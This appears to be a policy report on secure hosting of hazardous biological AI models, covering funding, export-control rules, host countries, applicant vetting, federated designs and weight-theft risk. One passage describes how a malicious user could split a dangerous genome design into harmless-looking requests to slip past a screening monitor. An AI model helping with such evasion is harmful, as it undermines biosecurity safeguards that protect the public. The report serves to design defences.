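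Carter and Butchello advise funders of biological AI to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and to pay for new platforms where none exist. This would reward developers for restricting risky models, whereas today they usually bear the extra cost. Carter and Butchello also want funders to pay for standard licences, tools for verifying users and methods of assessing risk, which would be good value because every host could use the same ones.

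Rivera proposes that the Department of Energy pay to build and maintain computing at its national laboratories, and open it to academics and other groups with few resources. This would avoid a funding gap between building a system and running it, but the host would depend on yearly decisions in Congress. NAIRR's operations centre cannot buy computers for researchers with its $7 million a year, so NAIRR would need a partner similar to the department.

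None of these proposals includes a detailed budget, and how to fund ordinary TREs is also unsettled. *Funding of TREs The NHS Infrastructure & Beyond*, a University of Aberdeen meeting notice, calls their funding and sustainability a "major concern". It cites the Sudlow report, a review of British health data, which recommended a transparent investment strategy and clear models for recovering costs.

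As a workable compromise, a government could pay the fixed costs, including security and the staff who vet users, and charge only for heavy computing. Under the sample budget, the public would pay about $1.5 million a year, and a team that sent a few queries would pay almost nothing. A team that wanted to retrain a large model would put the cost in its grant application, as it would for any other expensive equipment. Funders would need a small reserve for applicants without grants and for urgent work during an outbreak.

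### When the money ends

In January 2026 OpenSAFELY closed research access to the records held by Optum, one of its two main data suppliers, until Optum and NHS England could agree on funding. OpenSAFELY described the closure as temporary. Optum supplies software to family doctors, so it had to keep the records even while researchers couldn't use them. A host that existed only to guard dangerous models would have no such reason to keep paying to protect them.

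A host short of money could let security weaken before it closed. It might continue to answer queries while leaving a reviewer's job unfilled, and users would notice little difference. Its agreement with developers could require it to stop admitting users when certain posts were vacant.

A bankrupt developer poses another risk, because its creditors may want to sell the model. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder bought the assets, but a court looking for the best price would not necessarily choose the safest buyer for a hazardous model. A deposit agreement could give the host the right to keep or delete its copy if the developer failed, but the terms would have to hold up in bankruptcy court.

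Deletion is the cheapest way to close an environment because model weights, unlike nuclear waste, can be destroyed for almost nothing, provided the host knows where every copy and backup is. But vaccine researchers would lose the model, and anyone who still had the code and training data could rebuild it. The host could instead take the weights offline and store them until a new host is ready. Under the sample budget's assumptions, this would cost $400,000 a year: $320,000 for two employees and $80,000 for storage, legal work and an audit. A host could set aside $800,000, enough for two years, before it accepted its first model.

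## Which country should host, and whether foreign researchers can get in

Even a well-funded host can lose its users in an evening if the government where it operates orders it to shut them out. For example, the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

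The concern was hacking rather than biology, but a host of biological models would be just as exposed. A scientist in Nairobi can query a model in California, but the computers and the people who run them are still in California. A court there can order the host to hand over its logs, police can seize a server, and export officials can decide which nationalities may use the model. Visa officers can turn away a foreign engineer the host wants to hire, or a scientist who must work on site because the model is too sensitive for remote use.

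### Which US rules cover pathogen models

Five US rules could affect a host's foreign users, and they define a foreigner in different ways.

| Rule | Does it cover a pathogen model? | Test for foreigners | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department export rules | Possibly | Destination, or a person's citizenship or permanent residency | In force, but their reach over remote access is disputed |
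| Commerce rule on data centres | No, only chips and computing power | Where a company or its parent has its headquarters | In force since 19 November, open for comment until 19 January |
| Justice Department rule on bulk data | No, mainly data about Americans | Residence, employer and ownership | In force |
| NIH ban on countries of concern | No, it protects data from human participants | Where the institution is | In force since April 2025 |
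| NIH draft policy on controlled access | No, only human data | Countries of concern | Apparently still a draft |

The export rules matter most for pathogen models. They restrict many dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the technology needed to develop or produce them, but they have no entry for biological AI models. They briefly had an entry for the weights of general AI models. It exempted published weights and applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The largest version of ESM3 used about a hundredth of that. Commerce never enforced the entry and removed it in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

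The export rules might cover three things a US host would do. The simplest is sending weights to another country, because that is an export in the ordinary sense. It needs a licence only if the weights count as controlled technology.

Letting a foreign employee work on the weights inside the United States can also count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. According to the essay, direct access to weights is probably such a release. A host with foreign engineers might therefore need licences for its own staff.

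The dispute is over whether answering a foreign user's queries counts as a release under the deemed-export rule. Commerce said in 2016 that technology isn't released to someone merely because they could see it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who uses a model through an API sees neither its weights nor its code. Commerce could respond that users can train a copy on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to working out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. That is also possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By this reasoning, the June order had a weak legal basis, but Commerce lifted it before any court had settled the question, so a host can't assume a court would agree.

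Commerce would have a stronger case against a pathogen model. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop an item on the export list. The June letter named no such item, but many dangerous viruses are on the list. A set of mutations that helps a listed virus evade immunity looks much more like controlled technology than advice on fixing software. Commerce does not appear to have published guidance on this, so a host would have to ask the department or risk breaking the export rules.

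Commerce could also restrict a model without adding it to any list. It can notify a company by private letter that the company now needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department has often done this to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Such a letter takes effect at once and the government does not publish it, so a scientist abroad could lose access without learning why.

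A secure environment may make these problems worse. The export rules generally exempt information that is already public and research that scientists intend to publish, so they should not cover Evo 2's published weights. If a developer keeps a similar model in an enclave for safety, it gives up the exemption, and foreign scientists may need a licence that they would not have needed if the developer had put the model online.

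### The new rule on data centres

The November rule covers computing power, not models. Commerce previously said that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that guidance. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. It can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre that later takes on such customers.

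Few enclaves would reach the threshold, which equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The sample environment in the budget above had 64. An enclave inside a large commercial data centre could still be affected, because the operator must find out who owns its customers and would probably pass those questions on to the enclave.

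### Rules written for human data

The Justice Department's rule is meant to keep large collections of sensitive data about Americans away from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It bans some transactions that would give those countries, or people closely tied to them, bulk data on human genes and proteins. UIC's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program* lists the threshold for genomes as 100 Americans. The rule covers anonymous data too, but it excludes pathogen data, even when it is part of a human dataset. The rule therefore doesn't cover a table of virus mutations, though it may cover the genomes of the patients who caught the virus.

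The rule mainly concerns commercial deals. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the department said that an American researcher could still share data with a colleague in one of these countries if nobody was selling the data or licensing access to it. A host that charged users a fee might therefore have more trouble than one that did not.

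NIH's own ban is stricter because it applies whether or not payment is involved. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) closed the agency's controlled-access repositories to institutions in the same six countries from 4 April 2025. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, from genomes to images of faces. The policy would not apply to research that produces only non-human data. NIH also proposed to limit its existing policy on sharing genomic data to human genomes. Comments closed on 18 March, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

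Data from some virus experiments would be hard to classify under the draft. If a laboratory infects human cells and records which human genes become active, the results are human data, but the genome of the virus is not. A measurement of how tightly a viral protein attaches to a human one could arguably be classified either way. NIH would need a separate rule for hazardous pathogen data if it wrote the stopgap version of the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues want.

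### Europe, Britain, Switzerland and Singapore

The EU, Britain and Switzerland belong to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that agree on which pathogens and related technology to control. Their lists therefore resemble the American one and, like it, leave unclear whether a trained model counts as technology.

In the EU, making controlled technology available electronically to someone outside the bloc counts as an export. That would cover a download of controlled weights, but whether it covers the answer to a query is less clear. EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a German host would not normally need a licence just because a user in Germany was Chinese. EU law does restrict technical help to visiting foreigners when the help could contribute to a weapon. The EU writes the common list of controlled items, but each member country issues its own licences,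 so hosts in different countries could get different decisions on the same request.

British export law works in much the same way, and it restricts some transfers inside Britain when the exporter knows that someone will use the technology for a weapon abroad. Britain also vets many foreign scientists before they come to work on sensitive subjects. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries are exempt, but citizens of Kenya and China are not. The vetting is part of the immigration system, so it would apply to a researcher who visited a British enclave but not to one who logged in from Nairobi.

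Switzerland is outside the EU and sets its own export policy, though its list of controlled goods is very similar to the EU's. It has experience hosting international organisations and can grant them legal immunity by agreement, but an ordinary Swiss nonprofit such as IBBIS does not get that protection automatically. Russia has seen Switzerland as less neutral since 2022, when the Swiss government adopted EU sanctions after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

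Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China, which might make it acceptable to scientists from either. It is not in the Australia Group but controls similar items, including technology sent electronically. The November rule makes Singapore less attractive as a host, because Commerce now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement by meeting reporting duties. A Singaporean university might therefore find it easier to rent computers from an American cloud company than to buy its own, and the American company would remain under US orders.

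### Two applicants, four hosts

A virologist at a public research institute in Nairobi and a Chinese citizen who works at a German university both want to use a model that predicts how a respiratory virus could evade immunity. An American university built the model, which is unpublished and contains no human data. Both applicants have genuine vaccine projects. If they applied for access at four possible hosts, their outcomes would probably differ more than the scientific merits of their applications.

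| Host | Virologist in Kenya | Chinese citizen in Germany | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Probably admitted after a slow review | Probably refused | Whether the model's answers count as exports |
| US company | Admitted if her institute passes the company's checks | Probably admitted through his university | Whether the government intervenes |
| Swiss nonprofit | Probably admitted | Possibly admitted | Whether US rules still apply to the model |
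| International body | Probably admitted | Depends on the members | Whether the model would be there at all |

No rule bans Kenyans from the US laboratory. But if its lawyers decide that the model's answers are controlled technology, a Kenyan researcher will probably need a licence, because Kenya is outside the Australia Group. The laboratory might instead run her queries itself and send her results it has checked, though those could need a licence too.

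The tests in the Justice Department and NIH rules depend on where a researcher lives and works, so her Chinese counterpart would pass them unless, for example, he also held a post at a Chinese university. He may still count as tied to China under the export rules. Commerce applies its citizenship test to releases abroad as well, so giving him controlled technology in Germany could count as sending it to China, or to Germany if he has since become a permanent resident there. A cautious laboratory would probably refuse him before working through these rules, especially if it designs nuclear weapons. A law passed in December 2024 generally keeps Chinese citizens out of the non-public areas of nuclear weapons laboratories.

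The US company might find the Chinese citizen easier to admit than the scientist at the Kenyan institute. If the company approves organisations, as OpenAI does, a large German university with lawyers, a compliance office and written security policies could add him to its list of users. The Kenyan institute may do excellent virology but have none of these. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse organisations with majority owners in China, but this would not affect a German public university. The company's own rules could still change, and an order like the one in June would immediately end both scientists' access.

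The Swiss nonprofit would judge each person and project, much as IBBIS does with Microsoft's data. Swiss officials might require it to get a licence to serve Kenya. American export rules are a harder problem because they continue to apply to American technology after it leaves the country. The university might need a licence to send the weights to Geneva, and the nonprofit might need another to let the Chinese scientist use them. If a Swiss team had built the model on its own, most of these difficulties would disappear and the Chinese scientist would have a good chance of getting access.

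No international body hosts such a model yet, so predictions about this option are the most speculative. Kenya would presumably be a member and could argue for admitting its scientists. China might be a member too, but a majority could decide to exclude anyone with ties to certain military institutes. The United States could also prevent the university from depositing the model, and both scientists would then have access to a host that lacked the model they wanted.

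### Who the identity checks keep out

Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that a US government platform could deter foreign users, that scientists worried about their funding might not give their names, and that tests of legitimacy favour rich institutions.

These are reasonable concerns from people with relevant experience, but the interviews can't show how many scientists would stay away. Carter and Butchello name no participant whose listed employer is based in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so the report mostly records what experts in rich countries expect to happen to scientists elsewhere. A survey of virologists in Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo would cost much less than an enclave, and a host could commission one before choosing a country.

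An example shows how much the bias towards rich institutions could matter. Suppose 1,000 honest scientists apply, 800 from well-funded institutions and 200 from poor ones. If 2% of the first group and 25% of the second lack the expected documents, the host wrongly refuses 16 people from the first group and 50 from the second, with no gain in safety. Scientists from poor institutions make up a fifth of the applicants but about three-quarters of the wrongful refusals.

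Security standards can keep researchers out, just as identity checks can. FABBS, which represents scientific societies in psychology and related fields, warned NIH that its draft policy could concentrate data work in the few institutions able to afford the required systems (FABBS also thinks the draft treats low-risk and high-risk data too much alike). A host that runs the secure computers itself avoids part of this problem, because a user in Nairobi then needs only a laptop, a reliable connection and a way to prove her identity.

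The host can make the last of these easier by calling a known scientist in the same country for a reference, or by asking a regional body such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention to confirm that an institute exists and does the work it claims. These steps take staff time, but much less than rebuilding trust with a country whose scientists have stopped applying.

### Some exclusions are intended

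Security officials can fairly object that the system exists to keep certain people out. A state weapons programme could probably pass the paperwork tests more easily than a small clinic, so where a scientist lives can be useful evidence. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so a researcher in Beijing who means no harm might still be unable to refuse an official who asked for her results.

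This is a good argument for looking closely at the institution and the government that controls it, but a weaker one for excluding people by citizenship. The scientist in Germany works under German law, and a ban based on his passport would exclude him while admitting an American paid by the same weapons programme. His relatives in China could come under pressure, so the host might reasonably ask him more about his ties, and it would learn more from his answers than from his nationality.

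Broad bans also create security risks. China has many of the world's virologists, and the next pandemic could begin there. If its scientists can't use foreign models to study a new virus, they will use their own, and foreign hosts won't be able to see or stop their queries. A ban may still be right for the most dangerous data.

When the host refuses an applicant, it should say whether the reason is a policy, such as not admitting institutions controlled by a particular military, or a failure to verify something, such as the applicant's employer. The applicant may be able to fix a verification problem, while a policy is something people can debate and officials can review.

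### How to choose a country

No country is best on every count, so the choice depends on which weaknesses a particular model can tolerate.

| Place | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers, with large public and commercial computing | Sudden orders based on nationality |
| EU | Large public supercomputers and no general citizenship test | Licensing decisions vary by country |
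| Britain | A government institute that tests AI models, and public computing | Vetting can delay foreign staff and visitors |
| Switzerland | Experience with international organisations | US rules still apply to American models |
| Singapore | Ties to both the United States and China | New US licences for advanced chips |

Legal clarity is the easiest criterion to test. Before moving any weights, a prospective host could describe its model to the export authority and ask in writing whether it may send the weights abroad, employ foreign engineers and answer queries from Kenya. A country that can't answer within a few months probably won't answer quickly during an outbreak. The host should also ask how much notice it would get if the answer changed.

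Security depends on the country as well as the building. The host needs engineers who can detect a professional intrusion and a government willing to help when a foreign intelligence service is responsible. But a government with strong intelligence services may itself want to use the model, which is one reason to have outsiders check the logs.

Political stability depends on independent courts as well as lasting laws. Neutrality is a separate question, since a stable country may still be unacceptable to the scientists a host wants to attract. Switzerland's neutrality is an advantage, as it was when WHO chose Spiez for the BioHub, but the host would have to ask those scientists whether they trust the Swiss.

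Computing power does not narrow the choice of host much. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia processors and Britain's Isambard-AI has more than 5,000, while the sample budget includes only 64. The operator would have to reserve some processors for restricted work and isolate them. Replacing the processors later could require American permission if Washington extended its chip rules to the host country, as it has just done with Singapore.

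Protection from seizure and loss of service is the hardest to secure. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but a court can order the host's staff to unlock it. An international organisation could negotiate immunity from such orders, but its suppliers could still cut off service. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself.

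A host should therefore count every government that could lock out its users, including those of the model's developer and the cloud company. A Geneva nonprofit that ran an American model on an American company's cloud would be exposed to orders from both the Swiss and US governments, while a host in California would face only the US government. The nonprofit may gain little independence by moving to Switzerland unless it can also obtain a non-American model or its own computers. Keeping copies in several countries could protect against a local seizure, but each additional country would add a government that could lock users out.

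## One central host or several linked ones

Keeping copies of a model in several countries can let scientists keep working if one government closes a site, but it also gives thieves more sites to attack. Many proposals avoid choosing a single host by calling for a "federated" system. The term covers at least four designs with different risks.

### Four meanings of "federated"

| Design | What the hosts share | What a break-in at one host could expose |
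|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | The same weights | The whole model |
| Different models under common rules | A rulebook and a catalogue | The models at that host |
| A shared credential | Proof of who a user is and what she may use | No model directly, but a stolen credential could work at several hosts |
| Joint training | Changes to a model, but not the data behind them | That host's data and the latest version of the shared model |

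Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to predict how an influenza virus might escape immunity. If several enclaves hold copies of the model she needs, one committee approves her project and she works at whichever enclave has free processors. That enclave runs her code and checks her results. Every enclave has to keep its copy up to date, because an attacker will prefer one that installs a security fix a month late.

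If each host holds different models, a researcher finds the one she needs in a common catalogue and applies to its host. She may want to test the variants it proposes with a second model held elsewhere, which means getting them past the first host's output reviewer and applying to the second host. Neither host sees her whole project, so a malicious user could divide a dangerous design into harmless-looking pieces. *BioFirewall* (2026), a preprint, describes software that screens genome designs made with AI agents and includes a monitor that looks for such patterns across a series of requests. The preprint calls the monitor necessary but not sufficient, because new disguises could defeat it. To monitor requests across a network, the hosts would also have to pool their logs.

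A shared credential controls who is admitted and can work with any of the other designs. A researcher proves her identity once and shows the same digital proof to each host.

In joint training, usually called federated learning, a researcher submits a training program, and a coordinator sends the same starting model to every host. Each host trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, which the coordinator combines before starting another round. The finished model has learned from all the data without any host sending its data to another, but someone then has to host that model.

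### How a shared credential works

The most developed example is the Passport standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, describe how a request for restricted data travels:

1. The researcher applies to the access committee responsible for the data.
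2. If the committee approves, an issuer turns its decision into a digitally signed statement called a visa.
3. When she logs in, a service called a broker collects her visas into a passport. One may come from her university, confirming that she works there.
4. The host checks the visas and decides whether to let her in.

Under the GA4GH specification, a host must ignore a visa unless it has grounds to trust the broker, the issuer and the organisation whose decision the visa records. A German laboratory could therefore accept a Kenyan university's confirmation that a researcher works there and still have its own committee judge her project. The committee can also make its approval conditional on her job, so that the approval lapses if the university no longer vouches for her.

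GA4GH approved the Passport standard in 2019. Voisin and colleagues report working versions at the NIH, the Autism Sharing Initiative and ELIXIR, a European network for biological data. CINECA, a research project, set out to make such credentials work across groups of study participants in Europe, Canada and Africa. But adoption has been uneven. *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* describes a retrieval tool that did not yet support passports.

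The standard would need additions for hazardous biology. Under it, a user gets no new access after a visa expires, but existing access can continue for a short time. In one example in the specification, an access token lasts an hour, which is long enough to send many queries. A biosecurity host would need its own way to cut someone off immediately. It would also want hardware keys, because someone who stole one researcher's credential could try it at every host.

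Software cannot make a credential trustworthy either, so some organisation still has to vet the scientists. *BioFirewall* has a place to plug in a credential, but the preprint describes this as "an integration point rather than a deployed authority".

### The theft arithmetic

If a site has a 1% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, its chance of a theft over ten years is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). For five independent sites with the same annual risk, the chance of at least one theft over that period is 39.5% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If all five hold the same model, a theft from any one of them exposes it. A 2024 RAND report warns that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained" ability to abuse them.

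Nobody has good data on the true rate, so it is worth changing the assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|
| One site at 1% a year | 9.6% |
| Two independent sites at 1% each | 18.2% |
| Five independent sites at 1% each | 39.5% |
| Five sites at 1% each, with half of that risk from a flaw they share | 26.0% |
| One central site at 3% a year because it attracts more attackers | 26.3% |
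| One central site at 4.9% a year | 39.5% |
| Four independent sites at 0.5% and one at 5% | 51.0% |

Shared software can lower or raise the chance of at least one theft. If a common flaw accounts for half of each site's 1% annual risk, the chance falls from 39.5% to 26%, because more of the failures happen together. If the flaw instead adds 0.5% a year to the existing risk, the chance rises to 42.5%.

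A central site would attract more attackers because it would hold more of what they want. But it would have to be almost five times as likely as each of five linked sites to lose its weights in a given year before keeping copies at all five became safer. The whole security budget could also go to one site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites meant to protect models against the most capable states, with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND considers them possible with proven technology but acknowledges that these restrictions limit their general use. Fixed software would suit a host that only answers queries, but not a TRE, where researchers run their own code.

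In the last row of the table, the four good sites alone would have an 18.2% chance of at least one theft, and adding the careless host raises it to 51%. A network should therefore be able to expel a member and require it to delete its copy, though nobody can be sure that a hostile member has complied.

### Different models at different hosts

Dividing models among several hosts reduces how many can be stolen in one theft, but it doesn't change the average number lost. Suppose each host has a 9.6% chance of a theft in ten years, and the thief takes every model held there. Five hosts with one model each would lose an average of 0.48 models, the same as one host with all five. If the five hosts fail independently, there is a 39.5% chance that at least one model is stolen, but the chance of losing all five falls from 9.6% with a single host to less than 1 in 100,000.

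Whether one host or several is safer depends on what the models can do. If any one of them could help cause a pandemic, keeping them together is safer because it reduces the chance of any theft. Separating them is safer if an attacker would need several, but only when the hosts have different weaknesses. With the shared flaw in the table, there is a 4.9% chance that a single attack method exposes all five models.

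### What a single host would cost

With a single host, one government order could lock out every user, as the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June. The host could also set unfair terms, because its users would have nowhere else to go. Governments that distrusted it might build their own hosts outside any common rules. The smallpox virus has two official repositories, in rival countries, and a similar compromise may be necessary for some models.

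A second site also protects against breakdowns. A host that is offline 1% of the time is down for almost four days a year. Two such hosts, if they fail independently, would be offline at the same time for only about 53 minutes a year. The extra availability could matter during an outbreak, but a second live copy would also raise the ten-year chance of theft from 9.6% to 18.2%.

An encrypted backup kept offline in another country would be a cheaper precaution. Three organisations could each hold part of the key, and any two parts would be enough to open it. If the backup had a 0.1% yearly chance of theft, the total risk over ten years would rise only to 10.5%. The backup would help if a host closed, went bankrupt or was ordered to stop, provided that the developer's government had let the copy leave the country. It would not help with a brief outage, because restoring the model might take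 days.

### When a refused applicant tries another host

Several hosts also give a malicious applicant several chances. If each host independently catches 90% of such applicants, one who applies to five hosts has a 41% chance of getting into at least one. A single lenient host is enough to allow misuse, because a model built only for biology cannot refuse a dangerous request.

Countries can undercut each other in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that their data rules will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar ones. They think this is achievable because no country gains from the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for agreeing on how to share data.

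Export control offers a model for sharing refusals. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), before licensing an export, a member must consult any other member that has denied an essentially identical one, such as the same biological agent going to the same recipient. The duty ends if the denial expires or the member that issued it withdraws it. After consulting, each government still makes its own decision.

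AI hosts could adopt a similar rule for requests by the same person or laboratory to use the same model, or one with similar abilities. A second host would learn why the first was worried before deciding for itself. The Australia Group's rule does not cover denials of items missing from the group's lists, so AI hosts would have to decide whether their own rule covered models that nobody had yet graded. The group also faces renewed criticism, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025).

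Hosts could not easily use the Passport standard to share records of refusals. Its five standard visa types cover only a user's affiliation, status, agreements, approvals and linked accounts. Hosts could agree on a new type for refusals, but any host that did not support it would have to ignore it. A separate channel would work better because it would not depend on what the applicant presents.

### Errors and privacy in refusal records

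Most people on a list of refusals would probably be innocent. The host in the earlier example wrongly refused 66 honest scientists. If it also caught one malicious applicant, 66 of the 67 people on its list would be innocent. Hosts that automatically copied one another's refusals would shut all 66 out of the whole network, whereas a second host that reviewed the applications itself might admit some of them.

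Linked hosts should share a refusal only if it was based on suspected misuse, not if it was caused by missing documents. They should tell the applicant about her entry in the shared record and let her challenge it. If her appeal succeeds, every host should remove the entry. Entries should otherwise expire after a fixed period, such as two years, unless a host gives reasons for renewing them.

The list would also be sensitive. It could reveal which virus a drug company was studying, or help a government find scientists whose work it disliked. Members of the Australia Group must keep the information they exchange confidential, according to a WTO document that lists the membership criteria. AI hosts may compete, which makes such promises harder to trust. A neutral body could hold the list and tell a host only that another host had raised a concern about an applicant. The two hosts could then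 discuss the case directly, and nobody would need to browse the names.

### What proposals would link together

No network of secure environments for hazardous biological models appears to be operating yet. The nearest proposals concern data. Judd wants US agencies to keep their own datasets and security rules but let researchers search all the data through one interface. He expects this to reduce disputes over which agency gets custody of the data. A microbiologist may now have to go through separate approval processes for ten or more databases. Under his plan, she would have one process and one basic agreement, with extra conditions for riskier data. Studies of how listed pathogens behave, for example, would require biosafety credentials from her institution and monitoring of her use.

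Judd warns that pooling federal datasets without tiered controls would create a single target for attackers. Leaving the data with each agency reduces that danger, but a common interface brings some of it back, because one approved user could collect pieces from many agencies. His plan therefore includes monitoring across datasets. CEPI's planned platform is also federated, with data left in place.

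Bloomfield and colleagues would jointly train only the shared misuse detector at BDL-4, not biological models. Suspicious behaviour is rare, so a single host may see too few cases to train a detector on its own.

Carter and Butchello favour existing scientific communities for the riskiest tools, but think a new independent platform may work best for lower-risk ones, where many users want to compare similar models. Communities know their members, which helps them decide whom to admit, but this is not a reason for each community to store its own copy of the weights.

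### The limits of joint training and confidential computing

Joint training protects data less than it may appear to, because the changes a host returns can reveal something about the data behind them. A dishonest host can also send changes that damage the shared model or give it a hidden flaw.

Joint training may also conflict with Bloomfield and colleagues' rule against exporting weights trained on highly hazardous data, because in every round each host sends out changes to weights it has just trained on such data. If the rule covers those changes, hosts could not jointly train a dangerous model without an exception for transfers between approved hosts. Each transfer would also give thieves another chance to steal the changes. For a model the size of the largest ESM3, 1,000 rounds would move roughly 390 terabytes to and from each host unless engineers compressed the changes.

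Another risk is that the host's own staff might look at what they guard. Confidential computing uses special processors that decrypt data only inside a protected area, which is meant to keep even administrators from reading it. SecurityWeek reports that RAND thinks confidential computing should be standard protection for model weights. Bloomfield and colleagues are less confident about using it to hide data throughout a research project, and note that the hardware is expensive and not yet widely available to academics.

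These views are compatible because a host that answers queries with a fixed model can run the same approved program every time, while researchers exploring data keep writing new code and need to see its output. Even for weights, the protection is imperfect. Academic teams have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, sometimes with physical access to the machine, which a host's staff would have. The technique also doesn't detect dangerous questions from approved users.

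### Which design suits what

Model weights are best kept at one live site per model, with an offline backup, because a single theft exposes the whole model and people elsewhere can use it without receiving a copy. Different models can have different hosts, so developers could keep their general models while a national laboratory held a specialised one. A second live copy is worth the extra risk when an interruption could lead to deaths, or when many of the scientists who need the model cannot use the first site. Guarding the weights does not protect the training method, which RAND considers harder to protect because such knowledge is more widely distributed.

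The case for keeping data divided is stronger for training data, since measurements of virus mutations are most dangerous in combination. But the data should not stay on the server of every laboratory that produced it. A few national or regional TREs could each hold part of it under common labels, and researchers could send their code to each one. If a project needed to train a model on all the data, the hosts could consider joint training, but they would have to agree in advance which secure site would receive the finished model.

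Vetting benefits most from a shared system, provided that hosts share facts about applicants more readily than decisions about access. A scientist's identity, employer and training are the same wherever she applies, so one credential can cover them. Whether her project justifies access depends on the model, so the committee responsible for that model should decide. For the few most dangerous models, all the hosts could use a single committee. An applicant it refused could not try another host, so she would need an independent body to hear her appeal.
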